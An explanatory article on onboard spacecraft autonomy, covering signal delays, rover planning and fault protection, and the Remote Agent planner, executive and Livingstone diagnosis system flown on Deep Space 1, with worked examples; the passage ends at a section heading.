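# Onboard spacecraft autonomy, from Remote Agent to Mars rover planning

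## How spacecraft are commanded, and what autonomy adds

Onboard autonomy means software on a spacecraft that chooses actions based on goals and current conditions, without approval from Earth for each one. NASA first let such software control a deep-space probe in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent ran Deep Space 1, an experimental craft on its way to an asteroid. Later systems retargeted an Earth-observing satellite after it spotted an eruption, picked out rocks on Mars for a laser to measure, and kept a camera on a comet's nucleus during a flyby. Since October 2023, the Perseverance rover has planned much of its own daily schedule.

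Most spacecraft still spend most of their lives running lists of commands that people wrote and checked on Earth. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) review the history from inside the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that operates the agency's Mars rovers. They report that planning software is rarer in flight than on the ground.

### Why nobody steers a distant spacecraft live

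Radio signals travel at the speed of light, which is fast enough for joystick control only near Earth. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives one-way signal times of 1.3 seconds to the Moon, between 3 and 22 minutes to Mars, and 4 hours and 10 minutes to Neptune. Jupiter is roughly 35 to 52 minutes away and Saturn more than an hour. Sending a signal and receiving a reply takes twice as long. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that mission controllers therefore work with two times for every event: when it happens at the spacecraft, and when Earth can learn of it.

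When Mars is farthest from Earth, a picture from Perseverance of a rock ahead takes 22 minutes to reach Earth, and a command to stop, sent at once, takes another 22 to get back. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, put the rover's effective speed when it drives itself at about 92 metres per hour. At that speed, it would travel about 67 metres between sending the picture and receiving the command, far enough to hit the rock or drive over it.

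Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the extreme case of communication delay. It reached a distance of one light-day from Earth in November 2026. The week before, it had stopped sending science and engineering data, though its carrier signal (the plain radio wave that normally conveys the data) still came through, according to Head Topics' *Voyager 1 Becomes First Spacecraft to Reach One Light-Day from Earth*. Each command engineers send to investigate the fault takes a day to arrive, and the response takes another day.

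Contact is also intermittent. NASA communicates with its distant missions through the Deep Space Network, three groups of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia that the missions have to share. In 2023, *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network*, by the agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG), found the network oversubscribed. Over the preceding five years, missions had received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer tracking hours than they had requested. Some missions need several antennas at once. Voyager 1's signal is now so faint that five antennas have to be combined to detect it, according to NASA OIG's *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA's Growing Space Exploration Program*.

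A Mars rover is harder to communicate with than a probe in open space, because the planet's rotation hides Earth from it for about 12 hours a day. Its own radio is also weak. Curiosity can send between 500 and 32,000 bits per second directly to Earth, but up to 2 million bits per second to an orbiter passing overhead, according to *Communications With Earth*, an archived page about the rover. The orbiter stays within reach for only about eight minutes at a time, yet 99.9 percent of Perseverance's science data is relayed through orbiters, according to JPL.

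The totals are small compared with home internet use. *Mars Relay Network*, from NASA, gives averages for February to May 2026 that add up to about 3,190 megabits (400 megabytes) a day, carried by three orbiters for Curiosity and Perseverance together. Sending one day's data directly to Earth would take nearly 28 hours at the best direct rate. The relay is also fragile. A fourth orbiter, MAVEN, carried around 900 megabits a day until contact with it was lost in December 2025. The team on Earth therefore works from a selection of what the rover recorded, and gets it late, while the rover's own computer can always read the current battery charge and motor temperatures. This difference in information would be a reason to make decisions onboard even if there were no delay, and it applies even to satellites in Earth orbit, where the delay is negligible.

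### The daily cycle

Operators use much the same routine for orbiters, probes and rovers to work within these limits. On Perseverance it runs roughly once per sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Data arrive through an orbiter after the main work of the sol. Engineers check the rover's health and location. Scientists decide what they want next, and planners turn the requests into activities, each with an estimated duration, energy use and data volume.

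Specialists then write the command sequence, a list of commands that each run at a set time or after a set event. One sequence can start others. On Curiosity, as Moffi and colleagues describe, a master sequence starts a series of submasters, and each submaster starts the sequences for one group of activities. The times are fixed. Tools and reviewers on the ground check that the activities fit together before the sequences are sent, and the rover does not check this itself.

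NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* describes how the team sends commands to the Perseverance rover. At the end of the shift, the team reviews a "Radsheet", which lists the exact time to transmit each set of commands. The team must have reserved an antenna, the antenna must face Mars, and the signal must arrive just when Perseverance has woken up and turned its own dish toward Earth. A mission controller called the "Ace" transmits the commands, and the rover then carries them out without anyone monitoring it.

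Moffi and colleagues report an average planning shift of 6.5 hours; the mission's designers had hoped for five. Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, the time of day when data reaches the team in California keeps shifting. On some days the data arrives too late for the shift, and the team has to plan the next sol without knowing how the current one ended.

The method's strength is that people can read every command beforehand and run the exact list in a simulator. But the list also depends on predictions about a place where nobody can take measurements in advance, and the planners lose time as a result.

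### What happens when a drive ends early

Suppose a rover has to warm its wheel motors, drive to an outcrop and photograph it. (The times are invented; Moffi and colleagues use the same order of events to explain Perseverance's scheduler.) Planners expect the heating to take 40 minutes and the drive 90, but the heating time can vary with the weather and the driving time with how much the wheels slip. If the drive overran, the camera command would run while the rover was still moving. So the planners allow 60 minutes for heating and 120 for the drive. Heating starts at 10:00, the drive at 11:00 and the photographs at 13:00.

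On Mars, the motors are warm by 10:35, but the rover waits until 11:00 to start driving. The drive ends at 12:15, and the rover waits again until 13:00. It has been idle for 70 minutes out of three hours, with its computer awake and drawing on the battery. The planners budgeted energy for the full three hours, so they may also have dropped another observation because they calculated that the battery could not support it.

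Curiosity's telemetry showed this kind of idle time, which Moffi and colleagues attribute to cautious predictions of heating time. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, by Gaines, Doran and colleagues, uses the mission as a case study of a wider complaint that rovers often require a great deal of effort from their operations teams to reach their objectives.

Cutting the margins would be a poor remedy, because an overrun can ruin the next activity, while an idle hour only wastes time. A command sequence can recover part of the lost time with a condition that starts the drive when the motors are warm instead of at 11:00. Deciding how to use the 70 minutes is harder, because it requires comparing the remaining energy, the remaining daylight and the importance of each candidate activity. A team on Earth couldn't do that before the sol ended.

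### Fault protection, and where safe mode fails

The delay also prevents controllers on Earth from responding in time when a part malfunctions. Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, which is separate onboard software that detects dangerous conditions and responds with fixed, pre-approved actions. A typical rule specifies a measurement, a threshold, how long the measurement must stay past the threshold, and a response. The time requirement keeps a single bad reading from triggering the rule. On Perseverance, one such rule stopped a steering motor on sol 899 when the wheel was pushing against a rock and the motor's current had exceeded 2.5 amperes for more than two seconds.

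Fixed responses can themselves cause harm. Perseverance had a separate rule for motors that stalled, and Verma and colleagues report that on four sols between 897 and 1052 this rule led to brakes closing before the motor had slowed enough. Engineers allow each motor only five of these "hard brakes" in its lifetime, and one motor had used three within 156 sols. The team halted driving and traced the problem to the wiring. Brakes shared control channels in pairs, so the brake on a stalled motor could not close until its partner had also stopped. The team changed nine parameters so that the gentler overcurrent rule would act first, and the rover drove again on sol 1066. People did all of this reasoning, and the onboard software did not check the response against its effects.

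When a local response is not enough, fault protection can put the whole spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state that preserves power, heat and radio contact. The spacecraft stops other activity and waits for commands from Earth. An orbiter will typically turn its solar panels to the Sun and an antenna toward Earth. The team may take days to find the cause, but a probe in cruise or a rover parked on level ground usually loses only time.

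Commanding a spacecraft from Earth in this way requires it to wait for instructions, which it cannot do during a landing. Spaceflight Now's *What to expect during Perseverance's landing on Mars* (2021) listed the signal of atmospheric entry for 3:48 p.m. Eastern time and the signal of touchdown for 3:55, with Mars 204 million kilometres away. Radio takes a little over 11 minutes to cover that distance, so when engineers heard that the descent had begun, the rover would already have been on the ground for about four minutes, whether or not it had landed safely. According to JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA's Martian Explorers*, the rover would be mostly beyond the Martian horizon as seen from Earth for the final two minutes of the descent, and only orbiters could pick up its signal.

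A probe that passes an asteroid at 10 kilometres per second, with a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, travels 24,000 kilometres between reporting a fault and receiving advice. If it waits in safe mode during the encounter, it survives but misses the observations it was built to make. For flybys and similar events, engineers usually switch off the responses that would halt the sequence and provide backup equipment and alternative actions, so that the spacecraft can continue despite a fault.

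### Slow computers

Software that does better than a fixed rule has to run on a computer with little processing power. A single charged particle passing through a spacecraft's electronics can flip a bit in memory or cause a short circuit that destroys a chip, and the accumulated radiation wears out transistors over the years. Radiation-hardened processors use sturdier circuit elements, redundant storage cells and memory that corrects its own errors, but these protections make the processors slower. The market for such chips is also tiny, qualification takes years, and project managers prefer parts that have flown before. Electrical power is scarce too. Perseverance's nuclear source supplies only about 110 watts for the whole rover.

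| Spacecraft | Launch | Processor | Clock speed | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | 1998 | RAD6000 | about 20 to 25 MHz | 128 MB |
| Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) | 2000 | Mongoose V | 12 MHz | 256 MB |
| Perseverance | 2020 | RAD750 | up to 200 MHz | 256 MB |

An ordinary laptop runs several processor cores at 3,000 MHz or more. In the 22 years between the first and last rows of the table, clock speed grew about tenfold and memory doubled. Autonomy software also has to share the processor with the other software that keeps the spacecraft working, so its designers often accept a decent plan found quickly instead of the best plan. Extra hardware can relieve this limit for one task. Perseverance has a second RAD750 for vision, paired with a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for image processing. Verma and colleagues report that this unit processes stereo images in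 milliseconds, so the rover can analyse the terrain ahead while it is moving.

### Three things that go by the name of autonomy

Engineers and press officers use the word "autonomous" for almost anything a spacecraft does unattended. A single drive by Perseverance includes three quite different examples.

A fixed automatic response links one condition to one action, such as stopping a motor when its current stays too high for too long. Feedback control measures a quantity repeatedly and adjusts an output to keep that quantity near a desired value. After an overcurrent fault, Perseverance's motor software uses feedback to keep controlling the motor as it slows, until the brakes close, which prevents the backward spin that caused the hard brakes. A rover's AutoNav system chooses actions to reach a goal. People give it a destination, and it builds a terrain map from camera images, compares possible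 paths between waypoints and chooses one itself.

Only choosing actions from goals counts as onboard autonomy in the sense defined at the outset. The line between following fixed rules and choosing is not sharp, because a large enough set of rules can look like choice and every planner contains fixed rules. A workable test is whether engineers could have listed beforehand what the spacecraft would do in each case. They could for a motor cutoff but not for rover AutoNav, and much of the difficulty of testing such software comes from being unable to make that list.

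Autonomous navigation can greatly increase how far a rover drives in a sol. Between sols 1096 and 1159, Perseverance crossed ground so cluttered that the rover's AutoNav software, with its cautious settings, could not reliably find a way through. People planned those drives instead, and only as far as they could see in the images. Verma and colleagues report that these drives averaged 43 metres per sol, compared with 130 for drives that used AutoNav. Some of the difference must come from the terrain, so the software accounts for only part of it.

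*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, arguing that a spacecraft able to reconfigure its own functions would have too many possible states and behaviours for a team on Earth to manage over slow, low-bandwidth and interrupted links. The paper is a roadmap for unbuilt missions to places such as Neptune's moon Triton.

Most missions have carried only one or two of the functions that make up full onboard autonomy. A planner turns goals and constraints into a set of timed activities. Engineers call it a scheduler when people supply the activities and the software decides only which to include and when. An executive carries out the plan by issuing commands, and reacts when something departs from it. Diagnostic software works out which component has failed. Remote Agent combined planning, execution and diagnosis in one system. On other missions, software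 has chosen scientific targets, driven rovers, scheduled a rover's day, or guided a spacecraft past a comet or down to a surface, always within limits that people on the ground had already set.

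## Planning and executing from goals: the Remote Agent design

Remote Agent began as a six-month trial of whether existing AI techniques could run a spacecraft. Spacecraft engineers at JPL and AI researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center started it in May 1995, according to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues in *Remote Agent Experiment*, the technical report on the later flight. *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype*, by Pell, Bernard and colleagues, describes how the team joined a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program to conventional control software and tested the combined system in a mission on a simulated spacecraft. The demonstration succeeded that November, and NASA selected the design for Deep Space 1.

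The project first planned to make Remote Agent part of the spacecraft's main flight software. In March 1997 it rebuilt that software around code from the Mars Pathfinder lander and cut Remote Agent down to an experiment of at most six days. Development cost $8 million in all. The version that flew commanded the ion engine (which uses solar power to produce a weak thrust for long periods), the camera, the direction the spacecraft pointed, and some power switches. Conventional software ran everything else.

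Remote Agent's three main parts are the planner-scheduler, the executive and a diagnosis engine named Livingstone. Each part separates its general reasoning program from its model, which describes the particular spacecraft. For a new mission, engineers would write new models and reuse the reasoning programs.

A small interface program, part of the flight software from launch, carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. It could cut off those messages and stop the experiment at any time. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues count this as an important reason the project agreed to fly Remote Agent.

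### From two goals to a list of tasks

Controllers command Remote Agent through a mission profile, a list of goals stored on board. For the flight experiment, the profile held just two goals: spend an hour a day finding the spacecraft's position with optical AutoNav, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A program called the mission manager picks the goals for the next planning horizon, which is the period one plan covers, typically several days. It passes them to the planner, along with the state the executive expects the spacecraft to be in when the plan starts.

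The planner uses its model to work out the pictures and turns that the first goal requires but does not specify. In the model, finding the position requires images of certain asteroids. The model does not list these asteroids, so the planner queries optical AutoNav for them and adds an imaging task for each one. The camera must face the asteroid during imaging. If the spacecraft faces elsewhere at that point in the plan, the planner adds a turn and gets its duration from the attitude control software, which handles pointing.

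The planner records all this on timelines. The pointing timeline might show the spacecraft pointing toward Earth, turning, pointing toward an asteroid, turning again, and then pointing in the thrust direction. Each entry, called a token, is a stretch of time during which one value holds. Tokens cover both activities, such as taking pictures, and states, such as an engine on standby, so the planner can treat them the same way. The Deep Space 1 model had 18 timelines. Some held goals, some tracked the health of a device, some listed the tasks the executive would carry out, and a few were used only for the planner's bookkeeping.

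The model had 48 compatibility rules governing what could go on the timelines. Each rule specifies what else the plan must contain whenever it contains a given token. Bernard and colleagues print the rule for thrusting, which requires the engine to be on standby immediately before and after the burn, and the whole burn to fall within a period of steady pointing in the thrust direction. The burn uses 2,416 watts, which the planner adds to the draw of everything else scheduled at that time. It then compares the total with what the solar panels can deliver. A separate rule forbids taking pictures while the engine is thrusting.

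### Time windows instead of times

Instead of fixing times, Remote Agent's planner gives each token a start and an end that can both move within limits, and relates these events to one another in pairs. The standard way to write such a relation is the simple temporal constraint:

l ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ u

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times of two events, and l and u are the least and greatest time allowed between them. For a turn that takes between 30 and 50 minutes, t₁ is the start, t₂ is the end, l is 30 and u is 50. "Immediately after" means both bounds are zero. Keeping a burn "within a period of steady pointing" takes two constraints, one requiring the burn to start no earlier than the pointing does and the other requiring it to end no later. A clock time fits the same form if t₁ is the start of the plan.

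Each event then has a window, from the earliest time at which it can happen to the latest. When one window narrows, the constraints narrow others:

- The earliest t₂ is at least the earliest t₁ plus l.
- The latest t₂ is at most the latest t₁ plus u.
- The earliest t₁ is at least the earliest t₂ minus u.
- The latest t₁ is at most the latest t₂ minus l.

The program repeats these steps, known as propagation, until no window changes. If an event's earliest time ends up later than its latest time, no schedule can satisfy the plan's current constraints. Propagation uses only additions and comparisons, so even a slow processor can check a partly built plan each time something is added to it.

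### An engine burn, a turn and an asteroid

This example uses illustrative figures and simpler rules than those on Deep Space 1. A plan covers 480 minutes. It must contain a 240-minute engine burn and 60 minutes of asteroid imaging, which cannot start before minute 200. A turn between the thrust direction and the asteroid takes 30 to 50 minutes. The spacecraft points in the thrust direction at minute 0.

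The planner starts with the two goals unconnected. The spacecraft must point steadily in one direction for the burn and in another for the images, so the planner adds a period of steady pointing for each to the pointing timeline. These periods cannot overlap, and the spacecraft has to turn between them, so the planner must choose which comes first.

Engineers write heuristics, rules of thumb that set which option the planner tries first. If they put the images first, the images cannot end before minute 260, so the turn back cannot end before 290 and the burn cannot end before 530. The plan stops at 480, so the burn's window is empty. The planner then backtracks, undoing its choice and trying another. With the burn first, propagation gives the windows in the second column below.

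| Event | Window in the plan | Once the turn has started at 240 | Once the turn has ended at 288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn starts | 0–150 | done at 0 | done at 0 |
| Burn ends | 240–390 | done at 240 | done at 240 |
| Turn starts | 240–390 | done at 240 | done at 240 |
| Turn ends | 270–420 | 270–290 | done at 288 |
| Images start | 270–420 | 270–420 | 288–420 |
| Images end | 330–480 | 330–480 | 348–480 |

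In flight, the burn runs from minute 0 to minute 240, and the turn starts immediately afterward. The turn takes 48 minutes instead of 30, so the earliest start for the images moves from minute 270 to minute 288. The executive starts the camera then, and the plan remains valid. A fixed sequence written for a 30-minute turn would have started the camera at minute 270, while the spacecraft was still turning.

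If the turn had not finished by minute 290, it would have exceeded its 50-minute limit and the plan would have failed, even though the images could have waited another 130 minutes. Whoever wrote the model set that limit. Flexible times only help with variation that the model allows for, so a looser limit would have saved the plan.

The windows also depend on one another. If the burn had started at minute 150, the latest time allowed, the turn would have had to take exactly 30 minutes. Propagation shows that at least one set of times satisfies the constraints, but the plan could still fail for some turn durations between 30 and 50 minutes, and the executive cannot choose how long a turn takes.

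### Planning on a 20-megahertz processor

Remote Agent's planner was the first AI planner that NASA ran on a spacecraft's flight processor, according to Jónsson, Morris and colleagues in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*. Its plans were small, with 15 to 25 activities for the executive, 50 to 80 tokens in all, and 90 to 134 constraints. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each one, using about a quarter of the processor. The executive and Livingstone used another 20 percent.

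Backtracking can make the search much longer than the size of the plan suggests. Remote Agent's planner backtracked chronologically, meaning it always undid its latest choice first. If an early choice caused the failure, the planner could try every combination of the later choices before revising the early one, a problem engineers call thrashing. Ten later choices with two options each make 1,024 combinations.

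Thrashing became a serious problem shortly before the flight, when the project replaced a six-day scenario with a two-day one. The longer scenario had idle time between activities, which usually let the planner fit in whatever a goal required without undoing anything, but the shorter one removed that slack. Turns could also take more than an hour, while the planner's tests had assumed 20 minutes at most. Bernard and colleagues report that in the great majority of the planner problems found in the last four months, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed. The team worked around the problem partly by designing the new scenario to avoid the harmful combinations.

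An hour or more of planning does no harm if it happens in advance, so the model treated planning like any other activity, with its own timeline. A plan could include a task to prepare the next plan while the spacecraft kept working. After a failure, the spacecraft has no current plan to follow and has to wait for a new one. Bernard and colleagues considered the planner unsuitable for anything that needed an answer within seconds or a few minutes.

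The choice of programming language also added work. The team wrote Remote Agent in Lisp, a language long popular in AI research, because its members knew it and had code to build on, while the rest of the flight software was in C. Remote Agent had 32 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory, so the team removed the parts of Lisp that only programmers need, such as the compiler and debugger, and reduced peak memory use in tests to about 29 megabytes. They compressed the program to 4.7 megabytes for transmission. Nayak and colleagues give an uplink rate of about 1,000 bits per second, so sending it would take more than ten hours.

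Early on, data passed between the two languages was misread because their compilers arranged it differently in memory. Lisp also switched between concurrent tasks using a frequent interrupt that the spacecraft's software design did not permit, so the team had to rework that mechanism. After the flight, they began moving all three parts to C or C++.

### How the executive carries out a plan

A finished plan is still fairly abstract. It may contain "take navigation images" but not the commands to the camera. The executive breaks each task into commands when the task is due. It can run several tasks at once, holding a task back when it depends on another. It can also run a plan made on Earth or an ordinary command sequence.

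Many tasks require a condition to hold while they run, as an imaging task requires the camera to stay on. The executive handles this with a property lock, a record that a property must keep a given value during the task. If Livingstone or a sensor monitor reports that the camera's switch has gone off, the executive interrupts every task that relies on that lock and tries to restore the property. If it succeeds, the tasks resume. A command sequence would have no such record, so it would keep sending commands to the camera after it went off unless someone had written a check for that case.

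For many tasks, engineers wrote more than one method, and the executive picks one based on the spacecraft's current state. For example, to reach a given thrust when the engine is on standby, the executive makes sure that a power switch is on, sends the thrust level, and waits for confirmation before switching attitude control to the mode used during thrusting. If the engine is already thrusting, the executive just sends the new level. In any other state, the task fails.

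After a failure, the executive can resend the command or run a recovery that engineers wrote beforehand. It can also send Livingstone a list of conditions that must hold, and Livingstone returns one action at a time, such as resetting a device. The list needs to include conditions that other tasks depend on, because a local repair can cause damage elsewhere. On Deep Space 1, the motors that aimed the engine and those that kept the solar panels on the Sun communicated through the same circuit board. Switching the board off and on could restore contact with the engine's motors, but nothing would control the panels for a while.

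The plan stays in force during a repair as long as the task has enough spare time. If every recovery fails, or a task misses a deadline that the plan cannot move, the executive drops the rest of the plan and puts the spacecraft into a standby state. Unlike safe mode, this state does not count as a fault in the conventional flight software, and nobody on Earth has to intervene. The executive sends the planner the current state, including any device that no longer works, and the planner tries to find a new plan that meets as many of the goals as possible. If a camera switch is stuck on, for example, the planner can produce a plan that keeps the camera on throughout.

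In the example, a turn still unfinished at minute 290 would trigger replanning. If planning took 50 to 90 minutes, the new plan would be ready between minutes 340 and 380. Imaging could still start by minute 420 if the spacecraft was pointing at the asteroid by then.

### What flexible times gain

The Mars rover in the earlier example lost 70 minutes because no activity could use the time left over from the one before. In a flexible plan, activities share the time margin, so when one ends early, those after it have more time. A repair can use the margin too.

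Engineers need costly analysis to build fault tolerance into sequences for critical events, such as the manoeuvre that was to put the Cassini probe into orbit around Saturn. Bernard and colleagues expected Remote Agent to make such fault tolerance affordable for much more of a mission. A few days of flight with part of one spacecraft could show that the method worked, but could provide little evidence of its cost over years.

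Flexible plans are also less predictable. Controllers could not tell exactly when an event would happen, but they needed specialists at their desks for the important ones. The team gave them a file of predicted events. A ground display also took the start and end times the spacecraft reported and propagated them through the rest of the plan, as the planner would.

### Three models of one spacecraft

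The greater expense was the models, which people had to write by hand. Each of the three parts of Remote Agent needed its own, at its own level of detail. The ion engine, for example, appeared in all of them:

| Part | How it represented the ion engine |
|---|---|
| Planner | Four states (standby, starting up, thrusting, shutting down), with rules on their order, pointing and power |
| Executive | Procedures for reaching and holding each state, with the commands and confirmations |
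| Livingstone | Seven modes, including three for faults: beam out, controller hung, unknown |

No program ensured that the three models agreed. If engineers learned that the engine took longer to start than they had thought, someone had to work out which models were affected and change each one. The team had separate specialists for the planner, the executive and Livingstone. Bernard and colleagues admit that anyone who wanted to understand how Remote Agent handled a single subsystem had to talk to three people.

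Even a single model could be inconsistent, since its authors had written different parts under different unstated assumptions. A rule that looked right by itself could still combine badly with another. Small changes took so much analysis and retesting that the team sometimes left a known problem in the model and restricted operations to keep the spacecraft out of the situation where it mattered. Writing the goals was no easier, and only one or two people on the team could construct a mission profile, a task the report calls a "black art".

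Bernard and colleagues nevertheless conclude that abstract models need little adjustment, pointing out that the models for the executive and Livingstone did not change for a year and a half after April 1997. But during that period the project had told the team to keep contact with the flight team to a minimum, so few new facts about the spacecraft could have reached them. The executive's models started changing again once the two teams were talking. These changes were confined to the executive and did not affect the planner's model, which supports the conclusion. However, about 45 percent of the 233 problem reports filed against the planner concerned its model, and fewer than 10 percent concerned its search program.

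For later missions, Bernard and colleagues recommended that one group write all the models for a given subsystem. They also recommended that spacecraft specialists write the models instead of AI researchers, using simpler languages with automatic consistency checks. Systems engineers would still have to handle issues that affected several subsystems, such as power allocation.

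## Diagnosing and repairing faults from a model

Livingstone, the diagnosis program in Remote Agent, finds faults by comparing sensor readings with the predictions of a model of the spacecraft's components, a method called model-based diagnosis. Williams and Nayak (1996) set out the design in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, three years before it flew. They argued that a spacecraft can fail in far too many ways for programmers to write a response to each one before launch. For example, the Livingstone model of Deep Space 1 had 12 power switches, and Bernard and colleagues list seven modes (component states such as on, off or stuck on) for each. Those switches alone have almost 14 billion possible combinations of modes.

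### Fault rules on an Earth satellite

Most spacecraft rely on hand-written rules instead. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, by Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, describes the rules on EO-1, a NASA satellite that later also carried a version of Livingstone. Rule 50 monitors the battery's charge. It issues a message when the charge is below 85 percent, and between 30 and 70 percent it starts a sequence that switches off equipment and puts the satellite into a safe state.

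If the battery's voltage drops below 25.2 volts, a backup rule in the power electronics overwrites the recorded charge with 50 percent, regardless of the actual charge, so that rule 50 will trip. This dependence is not explicit anywhere in the software, and Hayden and colleagues warn that careless changes to such links could have severe consequences.

Rules like these are easy to write and inspect, and operators can switch off any one of them. One rule on EO-1 trips when the satellite begins to turn toward the Sun with its instrument covers open, which would damage the instruments. The same turn is harmless in the Earth's shadow, so operators disable the rule before such a turn and re-enable it afterward.

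A fault-detection rule usually checks a single measurement, so it cannot distinguish a failed component from a failed sensor. When a shared power supply fails, every device that depends on it can trigger its own alarm, and an operator has to work out the common cause.

Engineers give Livingstone a description of the equipment rather than a list of responses to faults. For a switch, they specify how it behaves when it works, how it behaves in each known kind of failure, and what it connects to. Livingstone derives the diagnosis and the repair from that description.

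### What the model contains

A Livingstone model represents each component by a few variables, each with a short list of possible values. One of the variables is the mode. Each mode can impose constraints on the other variables, and transitions set which mode can follow which. Williams and Nayak give the example of a valve driver, the electronic unit that passes commands to a valve:

| Mode | What the driver sends to its valve | What can happen next |
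|---|---|---|
| On | "Open" or "close", as received | A command can turn it off |
| Off | Nothing | A command can turn it on |
| Resettable | Not constrained | A reset returns it to "on" |
| Failed | Not constrained | It stays failed |

Components connect through shared variables. The driver's output is the valve's input, so a constraint on one affects the other. At each time step, every component makes either its nominal transition, which represents correct operation, or a failure transition. Engineers assign a probability to each transition. Williams and Nayak assume for simplicity that this probability does not depend on the component's current state, although a valve in motion is presumably more likely to jam than an idle one.

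Livingstone works with deliberately coarse values. Separate monitoring software sorts sensor readings into categories such as low, nominal and high, so a current of 0.3 amperes might reach Livingstone as "non-zero". Bernard and colleagues note that such categories can still support useful conclusions. For example, the direction in which a spacecraft drifts off its heading can be enough to show which thruster has failed, without thrust figures. Small changes in the hardware do not invalidate a model like this.

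Engineers also leave out distinctions that would not change the response. A switch may stick because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut, but if the symptoms and the remedy are the same, one "stuck" mode covers both. Most components in the Deep Space 1 model also had an "unknown" mode, which imposed no constraints and so fit any sensor reading. This let Livingstone diagnose a component as failed even when nobody had foreseen how it would fail.

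### From an unexpected reading to a repair

Livingstone starts each step with an estimate of every component's mode. When the executive issues a command, Livingstone receives a copy and predicts the readings that should follow if everything works. If a reading contradicts a prediction, Livingstone traces the mode assumptions behind that prediction. A set of mode assumptions that cannot all hold, given the readings, is called a conflict.

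A diagnosis has to change at least one assumption in every conflict. Livingstone tries combinations of modes from most to least likely. When a combination contradicts the readings, the program identifies the conflict and skips every other combination that contains it. This method, called conflict-directed best-first search, can rule out thousands of combinations after checking one.

The ranking comes from Bayes' rule:

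p(τ | O) = p(O | τ) p(τ) / p(O)

Here τ is one possible set of transitions, one for each component, and O is the set of readings. The prior probability p(τ) comes from the engineers' figures. The term p(O | τ) is 0 if the transitions contradict the readings and 1 if they guarantee them. The term p(O) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their order. An "unknown" mode allows the readings without guaranteeing them, so p(O | τ) is between 0 and 1. Williams and Nayak left how to estimate that value to further research.

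Livingstone then uses the same search to find a repair. It tries combinations of commands in order of preference until it finds one that would produce the configuration the executive has requested. Williams and Nayak illustrate this with Cassini, the Saturn probe, which had two main engines. Some valves on its propellant lines could open and close repeatedly, while others, called pyro valves, could change position only once. If the left engine overheated, the preferred repair would be to fire the two pyro valves leading to the right engine and open the remaining ordinary valves, because other working routes to that engine would use up more pyro valves.

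To keep the search fast, Livingstone considers only repairs that reach the goal in the next step. It also checks them with a shortcut that can miss a valid repair, but any repair it returns achieves the goal according to the model. Williams and Nayak later presented Burton, a planner for longer repairs, in *A Reactive Planner for a Model-Based Executive*. Burton returns the first action of a valid plan, then works out the next action from the new state, so it can compensate if something goes wrong. It avoids irreversible and potentially damaging actions unless a repair requires them.

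### A camera that reads "off"

This example simplifies the equipment and uses invented probabilities. A camera and a heater share a power line. The heater is already on, and its sensor reads "on". The executive sends a command to close the camera's switch, but the camera's sensor still reads "off".

The engineers have assigned these probabilities for a single step:

- The power line works (0.999) or is dead (0.001).
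- The camera's switch obeys (0.988), trips (0.010) or sticks (0.002). A tripped switch is off, but a repeated command usually resets it.
- Each sensor works (0.995) or freezes at its last reading (0.005).

Livingstone first checks the combination in which everything works. If that were true, the camera's sensor would read "on". It doesn't, so Livingstone rejects the combination. The camera conflict is {line works, switch obeyed, camera sensor works}. The heater's sensor is not in the conflict because it played no part in the prediction.

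The program goes down the list:

| Combination | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.977 | Contradicts the camera's reading |
| Camera switch tripped | 0.0099 | Fits |
| Camera sensor frozen | 0.0049 | Fits |
| Heater sensor frozen | 0.0049 | Skipped: contains the camera conflict |
| Camera switch stuck | 0.0020 | Fits |
| Line dead | 0.0010 | Contradicts the heater's reading |
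| Line dead and heater sensor frozen | 0.000005 | Fits |

A dead line would explain the camera's reading, but the heater's sensor reads "on", which gives the heater conflict, {line dead, heater sensor works}. The line can therefore be dead only if the heater's sensor has failed too, and that combination is less likely than several other double faults that the table omits. Among all the combinations that fit the readings, the tripped switch accounts for about 58 percent of the probability, the frozen camera sensor for 29 and the stuck switch for 12.

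The easiest repair for a tripped switch is to send the command again. If the sensor then reads "on", the switch had tripped and the repair has worked, because the reading would not have changed if the switch were stuck or the sensor frozen. If the sensor still reads "off", the probability that the switch had tripped falls below 2 percent, since a reset fails only about one time in 80. The probability of a frozen sensor rises to about 69 percent, and that of a stuck switch to about 28 percent.

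Retrying the switch again would reveal little, but a test picture would distinguish the two leading candidates. If image data arrives, the camera is on and the sensor reporting it off is wrong. Livingstone does not choose actions for what they would reveal. It retries the switch to repair the fault, and any new evidence is a by-product. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) proposes a planner that selects sequences of actions to narrow down an ambiguous diagnosis.

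An ambiguous diagnosis is sometimes enough to choose a repair. In one fault simulated for Deep Space 1, Livingstone could determine only that one of two thruster valves had stuck, but the same change of control mode would deal with either failure.

The search also worked on a larger problem in the 1995 trial that led to Remote Agent. The simulated spacecraft, a scaled-down Cassini, had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, giving up to about 10⁴³ combinations. Williams and Nayak report that in seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 combinations to reach its diagnoses and between 4 and 20 to find repairs. No search took much more than six seconds on a workstation of the time. Livingstone ended with two or three possible explanations each time because the spacecraft had few sensors. Real spacecraft commonly have few sensors too, since sensors add weight.

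### Revising a past diagnosis

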